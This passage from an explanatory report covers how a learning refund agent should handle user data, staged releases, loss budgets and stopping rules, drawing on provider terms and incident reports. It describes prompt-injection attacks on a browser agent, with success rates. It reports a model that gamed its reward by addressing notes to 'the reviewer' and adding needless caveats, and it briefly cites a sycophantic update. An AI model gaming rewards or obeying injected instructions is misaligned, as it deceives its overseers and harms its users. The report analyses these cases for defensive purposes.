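| Measuring quality | A random sample, with true outcomes | The shop has to know whether the agent works | When staff have scored the sample |
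| Training | Many traces, with rewards | The agent may serve later customers better | When the update is finished, although its effect on the weights remains |

Training has the weakest claim on the data because it mostly benefits other people, and its effect outlasts the trace.

OpenAI separates some of these uses. For its API, which lets other companies' software call its models, it distinguishes logs kept to monitor abuse from the data a feature needs to complete a request. Its staff may open a consumer's chat for reasons including support, legal matters and improving the models, and users can opt out of the last. But business customers who volunteer their API data agree to its use for quality measurement and training together. The shop would do better to offer a separate setting for each, since a customer might let a clerk check whether a refund arrived but refuse to let the conversation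 be used for training.

### What providers' terms allow

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub train on individual users' data unless those users opt out, and exclude business customers' data by default.

| Service and date of terms | Training on individuals' data | Retention | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August 2025 | On unless the user turns it off | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Excluded |
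| ChatGPT and Codex, 2026 | On unless the user opts out | Opting out doesn't delete chats | Excluded unless they opt in |
| GitHub Copilot, April 2026 | On unless the user opts out | No period in the announcement | Excluded |
| Cursor, September 2026 | Allowed when Privacy Mode is off | While the account is active, or longer if needed | No separate rule in the overview |

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as a new choice about whether users' data may be used for training, which existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained only on data from users who had chosen to allow it. The terms also cover Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when people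 use it from a consumer account. Anthropic won't use deleted conversations in future training, but the announcement makes no such promise about models already trained.

OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that training is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, and that opting out affects only new conversations. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in it, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for training on the full environment the agent worked in, and the ChatGPT setting doesn't change it.

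GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) gave users 30 days' notice before training began on 24 April. The training data includes prompts, accepted suggestions, the code around the cursor, file names and how a programmer moves through a project. It can also include any private code that Copilot processes while a programmer is using it. GitHub doesn't train on private code "at rest", meaning code that is only stored on its servers.

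Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* rules out training on customers' data while Privacy Mode is on. With it off, Cursor may store and train on code, prompts and editor actions. So Composer's live updates should use data only from people with Privacy Mode off. Even with it on, Cursor or another model provider may keep conversations that trigger an abuse detector. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, dates this version of the overview to 3 September 2026. *Cursor*, an entry in Slack's app directory, gives the retention period and allows exceptions to deletion for legal duties and fraud prevention.

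Data terms can lag behind changes in a product or its ownership. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). Four days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Cursor had turned on a new service for paying customers without publishing data terms for it. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* is about an internal investigation in the weeks before the purchase closed. The investigation suggests that Cursor's staff couldn't immediately rule out that data had reached SpaceX, but it doesn't establish that any did.

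### Why an agent's trace exposes more than a chat

A chat mostly contains what the user chose to type. An agent's trace also contains files and tool results that the user may never have looked at and that may belong to somebody else. If the refund agent opens the wrong order at step 3, another customer's address enters the trace.

Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, was an extreme case. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the independent tester cereblab (2026) recorded the traffic that version 0.2.93 sent from the tester's own computer. In one test, cereblab put a marked file in a project and told the agent to answer "OK" without opening any files. Grok Build still uploaded the project, including the marked file and the full history of changes. In another test, on 12 GB of random files, the conversation with the model came to 192 KB, while a separate storage channel carried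 5.10 GiB before cereblab stopped recording.

When the agent read a file of fake passwords, it sent them unredacted. The fake passwords didn't have the format of real access keys, so this doesn't rule out a filter for recognisable keys. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the upload included old versions of the project, so deleting a real password beforehand wouldn't have been enough if it had ever been in the project's history.

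Turning off "Improve the model" didn't stop the uploads, because that setting controlled only training. Another setting, which users couldn't see, controlled collection. The tests don't show that xAI trained on any of this code. On 13 July the uploads stopped after xAI changed a setting on its servers, and Musk promised to delete everything collected earlier. xAI also offered a privacy command, but cereblab tested it and found that it controls how long xAI keeps data, not what the agent sends. The Hacker News adds that in cereblab's comparison, Claude Code and Codex didn't upload whole projects. In November, *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) reported that a flaw in Grok Build had leaked sensitive data from thousands of users, including the company that makes it.

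Consent is also harder to get for an agent than for a chat, because the user often can't consent for everyone whose data is in the trace. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff and students from using a personal Copilot plan on university-owned code unless they turn off training and get written approval first. Without such a rule, a programmer who leaves the default setting unchanged could put an employer's code into a training set.

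### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. Its purpose-limitation rule requires companies to collect such data for a stated purpose and bars them from using it in ways incompatible with that purpose. If a customer sends a shop a photo of a broken vase to claim a refund, the shop can train on it only if it named training as a purpose when collecting it, or can show that training is compatible with handling refunds. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the customer.

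Each purpose also needs a lawful basis. Paying the refund is part of the shop's contract with the customer. For training, the realistic choices are consent, which the customer can withdraw, and legitimate interest, which requires no prior agreement but gives the customer a right to object. GitHub relies on legitimate interest for users in the European Economic Area and the UK.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, sets out a three-step test for legitimate interest in EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The test would apply to the refund agent as follows:

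1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Making the agent better at handling refunds should qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing. If practice with simulated customers would teach the same lesson, the shop can't justify using real ones.
3. Customers' interests and rights must not outweigh the shop's interest. What customers could reasonably expect matters here, and many people who ask for a refund won't expect to help train a model.

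The second step is the hardest for live learning to satisfy. Supporters of live learning say that real users provide situations no simulation can, so a shop should be able to name the situations it is missing. If those involve parcel lockers, for instance, that would justify collecting conversations about parcel lockers, but not collecting every conversation indefinitely.

The GDPR has a stricter rule for health data. It prohibits their use unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent, so legitimate interest alone isn't enough. Under a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, cited by the EDPB, a single sensitive item brings a whole set of data collected in bulk under the prohibition if the company can't separate the sensitive items from the rest at collection. The shop therefore has good reason to remove medical explanations for returns before adding anything to its training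 data.

Customers can ask the shop to erase their data, for example after withdrawing consent or successfully objecting to its use. This right has exceptions, including for records the law requires the shop to keep. The shop may therefore have to keep a payment record in its accounts after removing the related conversation from the training set.

### Deleting a trace leaves its effect on the weights

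According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reproduce it. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data from it or that ordinary queries could reveal such data. Regulators have to judge this case by case. If the model isn't anonymous, the GDPR still applies to it, and regulators must consider whether unlawful training also makes its later use unlawful.

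If a recorded reply contains the address "12 Mill Lane", behaviour cloning trains the model to give those exact words a higher probability. Training on rewards can have a similar effect, because if the agent repeats the address and the customer presses "solved", the update makes the whole reply more likely, including the address.

Researchers have extracted training data from some models, and the EDPB concludes that models can also reveal personal data accidentally in normal use. The studies it cites date from 2015 to 2024. They show that the risk exists, but they don't measure how often an agent that learns from new conversations every five hours would reveal personal data. Even if one version of the agent is found to be anonymous, the next may not be, because it has trained on different people's data.

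The shop can't remove the memory by subtracting the trace's original update. Each update starts from the weights that earlier updates produced:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + g(θₖ, Dₖ),

where θₖ is the weights before update k, Dₖ is the traces used and g is the change that training makes. Removing one trace from D₁ changes θ₂, and so changes every later step. Live learning adds a further complication, because θ₂ also influenced what the agent said to the next customers. Without the deleted trace, the conversations in D₂ would themselves have been different. Retraining from an old version on the remaining traces removes the direct effect of the deleted one, but it can't recreate the history in which the shop never used it.

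As a practical compromise, the shop could restart from the original weights every month and retrain on the traces it may still use. Each deletion request would take full effect within a month. This would take more computing and, because most of the traces would be off-policy, might produce a worse agent.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a training process can reveal about any one person. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ only in whether they include one person's data. A randomised training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

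Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means the results would be almost as likely without that person, and δ allows a small probability that this limit fails. Ignoring δ, someone who studies the finished weights can multiply their odds that a customer's data was in the training set by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, an initial estimate of 50% could rise to at most 52.5%.

To get this guarantee, developers usually cap how far each person's data can move the weights and then add random noise to the total. But every new update that uses the same person's data reveals a little more. After k updates, simple addition gives a total of kε, so 100 updates at ε = 0.1 give 10. The advanced composition theorem gives a lower total in return for an additional failure probability δ′:

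ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, this comes to a total ε of 4.8 + 1.05 ≈ 5.9. An observer who was 50% sure that a person's data was used could then become 99.7% sure, so the guarantee has little practical value. At Cursor's pace, 100 updates take three weeks, and a year has about 1,750. Keeping the total ε at 1 for someone whose data is in all of a year's updates would require an ε of about 0.005 per update. More precise accounting methods give lower totals for the same noise, but the total still grows with each update.

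The guarantee lasts much longer for people who appear rarely. If a customer asks for one refund a year and the shop uses the conversation in one update, the customer's total remains 0.1, but each reuse of an old trace adds to the total. The guarantee also has to cover the right person, because a limit per customer does little for a courier whose name appears in 400 customers' complaints.

The number of customers also matters. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a standard formula adds noise to each weight with a standard deviation of about 48 times the cap on one person's contribution. Suppose the shop trains a million weights on a week's 10,000 conversations, each from a different customer. After averaging, the total noise across all the weights is about five times as large as the largest possible update. With a million customers, it would be about a twentieth as large as that update. Choosing each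 batch at random from a much larger pool reduces the noise required, but a shop that needs fresh data doesn't have such a pool.

### Training on users' own devices

In federated training, each user's device trains a copy of the model on its own traces and sends only the change in the weights to a server. The server averages these changes and sends the new version back to the devices. This protects the raw conversations from a leak at the server, but both the averaged weights and a single device's change can still reveal personal data. Developers may therefore combine federated training with differential privacy and with encryption that reveals only the sum of the changes to the server.

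The method suits small updates best. At 16 bits per weight, a change to all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, compared with 2 MB for a change to a million weights. The method also makes user data harder to check. The server could still collect total counts, which would reveal a fall like the one in Composer's edits, but developers couldn't open the conversations to find the cause. Fake feedback from a hostile user would also be harder to spot.

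A more private option, which Kongsilp simulated, is to keep each user's weight changes on that user's device and never combine them. What the agent learns about one person then can't reach another through the shared weights, and deleting the personal weights removes it completely. But each agent learns from only one user's feedback, and in Kongsilp's simulations a single misread reaction sometimes ruined an agent.

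### Keeping audit logs apart from training data

Auditors want complete records, while privacy rules favour keeping as little data as possible for as short a time as possible. Removing addresses and photos doesn't fully resolve this conflict, because the shop can't properly compare a candidate's probabilities with the logged ones if the candidate is given edited text.

The shop can keep two data stores. The audit store would hold full traces until a fixed expiry date, encrypted with a separate key for each customer and accessible only to a few named staff. Tests of a candidate on old conversations would run inside this store, and the shop would export only the totals. To erase a customer's traces, the shop would destroy that customer's key, which would also make backup copies unreadable. The training store would hold only conversations that the shop has permission to train on, with placeholders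 instead of names, addresses and passwords. A list of the traces used in each update would let the shop find the versions affected by a deletion request or a bad batch.

A thirty-day expiry leaves enough time to receive the bank's confirmation and compare about four weekly updates, but not to investigate a change that builds up over six months. To study such slow changes, the shop could keep a small random sample for longer, with customers' agreement, and store only counts for everyone else.

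### How opt-outs bias the data

People who allow training may differ from those who don't. Suppose 2,000 of the shop's 10,000 weekly conversations come from business customers, whose terms exclude training. The agent resolves 50% of their cases and 75% of everyone else's, which is 70% overall. If the shop measures quality only on the data it can train on, it will report 75%. The agent also won't be trained on business customers' cases, where it performs worst.

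Reweighting can help if some members of the missing group agree to take part. If 200 of the 2,000 business conversations are available, each can be given a weight of ten, provided that the businesses that agreed are similar to those that refused. Reweighting can't help if none are available. The big providers face this problem too, because excluding business plans removes a lot of professional work. Before April 2026, GitHub added interaction data from Microsoft employees and saw acceptance rates rise in several programming languages. This is some evidence that training on professional use helps, but the data came from one company's staff, and acceptance isn't the true outcome.

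OpenAI's feedback exception could add another bias. If dissatisfied users give ratings more often than satisfied ones, failures will be over-represented in the conversations OpenAI gets from people who have opted out.

Asking for a separate permission to measure quality would reduce the first problem. The shop could ask a random sample of customers, including those who refused training, whether a clerk may check how their case ended. Some would still refuse, but the shop's estimate of quality would include customers whose data it can't use for training.

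## How should an updated agent be released to users?

The shop has to let some customers interact with a candidate to find out how they respond to it, because old logs only show how customers responded to the baseline. Releasing in stages keeps a bad candidate away from most people. The table follows the order that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends and adds a held-back group at the end.

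| Stage | Customers who meet the candidate | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on logs | None | Bad replies to real messages | What customers do next |
| Silent running | None | Crashes, delays and disagreements with the baseline | Results of the candidate's own actions |
| Small share of traffic | 1% to 10% | Large, immediate failures | Small or slow changes, rare harms |
| Controlled experiment | Up to half | Small average differences | Slow effects, harm to small groups |
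| Full release with a group held back | Nearly all | Gradual decline since an older version | Effects that also reach the held-back group |

### Replay and silent running

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe a form of replay in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take recent de-identified conversations and replace the old model's reply with a new one from the candidate model. They then count the bad replies to forecast how often each kind of bad behaviour will occur after release. OpenAI can later check the forecast by making the same count on live traffic. In a study of GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

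This kind of replay tests only single replies, so it can't show how a customer would react to a premature promise of money.

In silent running, or shadow mode, the candidate receives live requests and the system records what the candidate would have done, but only the baseline acts. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses in medicine, because it can test accuracy and safety without risk to patients. Shadow mode suits a tool that summarises documents, since reviewers can judge a summary that nobody has acted on.

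It works much less well for agents, because an agent's actions change what it sees next. If the candidate would ask for a photo at step 3 but the baseline pays, the customer never sends a photo, and nobody learns how the candidate would have judged it. The shop can show the candidate the baseline's history at every step and ask what it would do next, but this measures the candidate only in situations that the baseline reached. A clone's error rate on expert traces has the same flaw. If the two versions disagree at 5% of steps, 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of 20-step conversations contain no disagreement. In the other 64%, every step after the first disagreement belongs to a conversation the candidate might never have had.

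Running the updated agent silently for a few days is still worthwhile because it can reveal crashes, slow replies and invalid tool calls on requests newer than the logs. Disagreements are harder to interpret because they may not mean the agent was wrong. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov et al., 2026) examines 9,370 actions that a support agent proposed and human operators rejected. In 37.2% of cases, the operator preferred another way of working or the step was optional.

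The company T-Tech used a copilot stage instead of running the agent silently. The agent proposed each important action, and an operator accepted or corrected it. Accepted actions took effect, so the agent had to deal with their consequences. Operators accepted about 87% of the clicks it proposed but only 51% of its messages to customers, so T-Tech could see where the agent was weakest before any customer dealt with it unsupervised.

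### A small share of traffic

The next stage, often called a canary release, gives the candidate a small share of real conversations. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank did this with an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Nubank first used offline tests to exclude unpromising versions. It then launched each of ten versions to 1% of traffic and increased the share from there.

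*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to the new version and monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours. For the refund agent, that means between 71 and 286 conversations. The shop would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the resolution rate of about 8 percentage points with 286 conversations, or about 16 points with 71. The bank also takes five days to confirm a refund, so monitoring would end before the shop knew whether any of the candidate's payments had arrived. A canary release this short can catch an agent that crashes or refuses every customer, but not one that is slightly worse than the current agent.

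Large services can miss faults at this stage too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic normally uses benchmarks, spot checks and small canary groups, but its evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed work made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

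If the wrong server lowered success by 20 points, an error affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the average success rate by only 0.16 points. Some users were affected much more than this average suggests, because the system tended to send their follow-up messages to the same wrong server. A learned update that failed on 0.8% of requests would be just as hard to detect as these infrastructure faults.

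Developers may need to monitor agents that work unattended for longer after an update. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three separate changes in its agent products. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user saying that people quickly notice a drop in quality when they work with an agent directly, but that in an automated pipeline the drop can stay hidden until three tasks later.

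### How many conversations an experiment needs

The controlled experiment is an A/B test of the two versions. If the baseline resolves a share p₀ of cases and the candidate p₁, the number of conversations needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of detecting a nonexistent difference to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The table uses the shop's baseline of 70% and its 10,000 conversations a week.

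| Candidate's true rate | Conversations per version, equal split | Time, equal split | Time, candidate on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 350 | Half a day | 3 days |
| 65% | 1,400 | 2 days | 10 days |
| 68% | 8,400 | 12 days | 9 weeks |
| 71% | 32,600 | 6.5 weeks | 34 weeks |

A candidate on 5% of traffic needs only about 17,000 conversations to show a one-point gain, because the baseline's rate is then known very precisely, but collecting them still takes 34 weeks. All these times assume that the shop checks the result once, at the end, and exclude the wait for the bank.

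The shop should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version of the agent, so that someone who writes twice about the same vase gets the same version both times. T-Tech did this in three experiments. In one, with about 15,500 customers in each group, letting the agent act alone when it was confident cut operators' time per customer from 227 to 139 seconds. Blind ratings of how well cases were resolved showed no statistically significant difference, though a small decline is still possible.

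An update can improve one measure while worsening another. Gupta and colleagues point out that a support agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult cases to people, so they also track self-service, the share of requests resolved without human help. Over successive versions of the card-delivery agent, satisfaction rose by 37 points and self-service by 29, so the higher satisfaction did not come from handing over more cases.

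Versions that did better in Nubank's offline tests also tended to do better with customers, on satisfaction and self-service. This supports using such tests to choose which versions to try, but the evidence covers only about ten versions of one agent. Good results with users can also be misleading, as in the A/B test of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

After the experiment, the shop can release the candidate to 95% of customers and keep the other 5% on the old version. Comparing the two groups for half a year could detect a difference of about 1.2 points. Both groups go through the same Christmas rush, so the season doesn't distort the result. But if fraudsters learn a trick from the new agent and then try it on the old one, results get worse in both groups and the comparison doesn't show the harm.

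### Keeping losses within a budget

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, offer a rule for how much traffic a candidate should get while its quality is unknown. A bandit problem is one in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the option it chose. Wu and colleagues require the total expected reward to stay above a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline alone would have earned:

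Σₛ μ(Iₛ) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t for every t.

Here Iₛ is the version used in conversation s, μ(Iₛ) is that version's true success rate, μ₀ is the baseline's rate, and t is the number of conversations so far. The condition has to hold after every conversation, so the shop can't fall far below the baseline in January and make up for it in December.

For the refund agent, take μ₀ = 0.70 and α = 0.05, so the required average is 0.665. Each baseline conversation adds 0.70 − 0.665 = 0.035 to a budget for experiments. In the worst case, a candidate fails every conversation and uses 0.665 of the budget each time. After 1,000 baseline conversations the budget is 35, which is enough for 35/0.665 ≈ 52 candidate conversations, or about 5% of the traffic, the same as α.

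The shop can send the candidate a larger share of conversations as evidence arrives. If the shop becomes confident that the candidate resolves at least 60% of cases, the expected loss is at most 0.065 resolutions per conversation, and the same budget covers 538 conversations. Once the lower bound on the candidate's resolution rate passes 66.5%, further conversations no longer use up the budget.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows:

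1. Calculate a range of plausible success rates for each version.
2. Pick the version with the highest plausible rate.
3. Work out the lowest plausible budget if that version handles the next conversation.
4. Use it if that budget is at least zero. Otherwise use the baseline.

A simpler method, BudgetFirst, uses only the baseline until it has built up enough reward to cover possible losses from all the later experiments. Wu and colleagues compare the two methods by regret, the reward lost by not using the best version from the start. BudgetFirst multiplies the usual worst-case regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), which is about 29 here. Conservative UCB adds only a term proportional to 1/(αμ₀), which matters less as the number of conversations grows. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than Conservative UCB in the worst case.

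Suppose the candidate's true rate is also 70% and the shop uses the paper's simplest confidence interval, adapted to yes-or-no outcomes. The constraint then lets the shop give the candidate all the traffic after only about 2,800 baseline conversations. Finding out whether the candidate is one point better takes far longer. In practice, the bank's five-day delay would delay the release, because until the first confirmations arrive, the shop has to allow for the possibility that the candidate always fails.

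The budget also doesn't protect any particular group. Losing 5% of the baseline's reward means 350 fewer resolved cases a week, and all 350 could involve parcel lockers without breaking the rule.

### When returning to the baseline isn't enough

Using the baseline always rebuilds the budget in a bandit problem, but it may not in a task with several steps. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that an action can look safe when the agent takes it but lead to situations from which even the baseline does badly.

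Suppose the candidate promises a refund that the customer isn't owed, and the shop switches to the baseline at the next step. The baseline might resolve only 40% of such conversations. Each such conversation then reduces the budget by 0.665 − 0.40 = 0.265 instead of adding 0.035.

Garcelon and colleagues therefore compare the expected total rewards of whole sequences of policies, starting from the same situation. They don't use the rewards actually received because bad luck could make even the best policy fail that test. Before using a new policy, their algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of its results, and it keeps the baseline if the new one might break the constraint.

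The guarantee for tasks that never end assumes that, under any policy, the agent can eventually get from any situation to any other. Money paid to a fraudster breaks this assumption because the agent cannot get it back. For separate tasks of fixed length, the condition takes nearly the same form as in a bandit problem, with each whole conversation treated as one choice. The shop should therefore choose a version at the start of each conversation and compare complete conversations. Some effects still carry over from one conversation to the next, since a fraudster who succeeds will probably write again.

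### Rare harms

Suppose the shop wants evidence that the candidate exposes one customer's address to another in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no incident in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so the shop needs about 30,000 conversations without an incident to exclude a higher rate with 95% confidence. If the candidate handles 5% of traffic, this takes 60 weeks. If one incident occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000 conversations.

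An agent that learns from its users changes long before then. With weekly updates and 5% of traffic, each candidate gets 500 conversations. If none of them shows the fault, the shop can rule out only fault rates above 0.6%. It can't safely combine fault-free weeks from different versions, because the latest update may have introduced the fault.

Replay can cover some of this gap, since a candidate can answer 30,000 logged messages without waiting for new customers. It would catch another person's address leaked in the next reply, if the reviewer recognises that the address is someone else's, but not one leaked after several new steps. Attacks also need separate tests. Attackers choose the requests most likely to work, so the failure rate among ordinary customers can't be used to estimate how often an attacker would succeed.

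### Limits, approval and a way back

Limits on actions reduce the damage from faults that no test has found. If the shop lets the candidate pay at most $50 per conversation and $1,000 a day, a faulty version can't lose more than $7,000 a week through payments. Nubank's agents can't make irrevocable decisions about credit, debt management or limits without human oversight. Gupta and colleagues also design each action so that repeating the same request has no further effect, because a language model may call a tool again after an unclear response, and the refund agent could then pay twice.

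A person can approve each irreversible step, as T-Tech requires for irreversible account changes. For other important actions, a second model, called a critic, estimates whether an operator would accept the proposed action, and the agent acts alone only when the score is high enough. T-Tech gives an example target where operators would accept 90% of the actions the critic approves. At that rate, the chance that an operator would accept all three such actions in a conversation is about 73% if the errors are independent.

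When a clerk approves the agent's payments, the release tests the agent and the clerk together, because a wrong payment that the clerk stops never reaches a customer. The shop should therefore treat removing the clerk as a new release.

Anthropic released its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, by relaxing such limits over time. The main danger was prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions that redirect the agent. Before the pilot in August 2025, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that safeguards cut the success rate to 11.2%. In the pilot, users controlled which sites the agent could visit and confirmed risky actions such as purchases, and Anthropic blocked some categories of site.

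The programmer Simon Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He acknowledged that Anthropic didn't recommend letting the agent act without supervision, so the figure doesn't describe the default settings.

In 2026, Anthropic opened Claude in Chrome to all paid plans and replaced user approval of every action with a classifier, though users can switch back to approving each action (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). By then Anthropic had adopted a harder test, on which 16.7% of attacks succeeded against the older model Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025. With the new safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. This is a large improvement in the company's own tests, but the new figures aren't comparable with the original 11.2%. And even if a thousand attacks all failed, the true success rate could plausibly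 be as high as 0.3%.

The shop also needs to be able to restore the baseline, so it has to keep the old weights, instructions and tool settings together and practise restoring them under normal load. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends triggering a rollback automatically after events such as a data leak or an unusual pattern of tool calls. The shop also has to decide whether the baseline may read notes that the candidate stored, because a rollback would leave any bad notes in place.

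If quality falls for one type of request, T-Tech can have operators resume approving the agent's actions for that type while the agent continues to act alone on the others. The operators' corrections then supply data for retraining.

A rollback only helps once someone has found the affected version. In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a change that exposed a compiler bug. It rolled the change back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but for Opus 3 only on 12 September, after noticing complaints from Opus 3 users.

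### The costs of caution

While the shop tests a better candidate, customers still on the baseline get a worse agent. If the candidate resolves 71% of cases and the baseline resolves 70%, an equal split for 6.5 weeks means about 325 fewer resolved cases than giving everyone the candidate immediately. Keeping the candidate at 5% of traffic for the 60 weeks needed to check for a rare harm means about 5,700 fewer.

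Those 60 weeks may still be worthwhile. If the candidate causes one harmful incident per 10,000 conversations, full release would produce about 60 incidents in that time and the 5% release about three. The slower release gives up 100 resolved refunds for each incident it avoids. That isn't worthwhile if the incident is a $30 overpayment, but it may be if the incident reveals someone's address to a violent former partner.

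Human approval also takes operators' time. When T-Tech stopped requiring an operator to confirm the end of each case, operators' average time per customer fell from 188 to 150 seconds. Borovkov and colleagues call this a 25% decrease, but it is 20% when calculated from those averages. Ratings of how well cases were resolved didn't change significantly, so the confirmation was probably not worth the time for those cases.

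Slow releases also leave the training data stale. A candidate on 5% of traffic produces only 500 on-policy conversations a week. Cursor could complete more than 200 of its five-hour cycles during a 6.5-week experiment. A service with a million conversations a day could collect the 65,200 needed for the same comparison in under two hours, which removes much of the conflict between speed and testing, but it would still have to wait just as long for the bank to confirm refunds.

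A small shop can save time by testing only whether a candidate is no more than two points worse than the baseline. If the two are equally good, this takes about 6,500 conversations per version, or nine days with an equal split. This test would be reasonable for an update that makes the agent cheaper or fixes a known fault. But an update that loses half a point still has about a 60% chance of passing, and ten such updates would leave the agent five points worse. If the shop keeps the held-back group on the original version throughout, comparing that group with other users will reveal the loss.

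## When should learning from live signals stop, and what should let it resume?

A shop that finds such a loss has to decide how much to stop. It can throw away a week's data, stop all updates, go back to an older version or take the agent out of service.

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Discard a batch | Training on this week's conversations | Lessons from earlier weeks |
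| Stop updating | All further learning | The current version and any faults it has learned |
| Restore an earlier version | Faults learned since that version | Payments already made, and notes the newer version stored |
| Stop the agent acting | New payments, refusals and messages | Instructions already sent to other systems |

Restoring an earlier version only works if updating stops too, because the agent would otherwise learn the same fault again from the same signal. Anthropic did both in February 2026, while training its Claude Mythos Preview model in test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that had never mentioned one, and piling on caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to weights saved three days earlier and changed the environments before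 resuming training.

Taking the agent out of service doesn't undo what it has done. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. The shop would also have to find out which payments are still pending and block them in the order system.

### What should trigger each response

The thresholds below are invented for the refund agent. In an audit, clerks check a random sample of conversations against the order system and the bank's records.

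| What the shop measures | When it acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among conversations marked "solved" | An audit doesn't show the share to be below 10% | Stop updating |
| Clicks on "solved", and results on an independent test | Clicks rise while test results fall by over two standard errors | Stop updating and restore the last version that passed |
| How often the agent pays at once, asks a question or calls a colleague | A rate changes by a quarter in a week for no known reason | Discard the batch; if payments jumped, stop the agent paying |
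| Who presses "solved" | One group's share of the clicks doubles | Discard the batch |
| KL divergence from the last fully tested version | It passes 0.05 | Stop updating until staff repeat the full tests |
| Training logs | Over 1% of traces lack propensities | Discard the batch |
| Payment records | Any entry is missing or altered | Stop the agent paying |

The independent test is useful only as long as nobody trains on it. Suppose the candidate and the last approved version attempt the same 1,000 simulated refunds. The candidate fails 70 that the approved version got right and gets 40 right that the approved version failed. The net loss is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of √110/1,000, or about 1 point. If clicks rose in the same week, customers are probably rewarding something other than a correct refund.

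Counting actions takes less work than an audit because nobody has to judge quality. Cursor used such counts to notice that Composer was putting off risky edits. Counting who responds reveals a different problem, such as a new feedback form that draws more replies from satisfied customers.

The shop should measure distance from the last version that people fully tested, because a comparison with last week's version can miss a slow drift. Suppose the share of chats ending in a warm promise starts at 20% in the tested version and rises by 2 points with each update, reaching 40% after ten. The KL divergence between one version and the next is never much above 0.001, and the ten steps add up to about 0.01. But the divergence between the tenth update and the tested version is 0.105, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If learning had to stop when divergence from the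 tested version passed 0.05, it would stop at the seventh update.

A large divergence is a reason to doubt that the old test results still apply, but it isn't evidence of harm. A small one is weak reassurance, since an agent could mistreat 2% of customers without changing the average much.

Missing logs matter because the lost conversations may be mostly failures. OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage to prevent alterations, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

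### One audit

Suppose clerks audit 200 conversations that customers marked "solved" and find that 12 had failed. The observed share is 6%, but the true share could be higher. The upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is the larger solution p of

|p − 0.06| = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/200),

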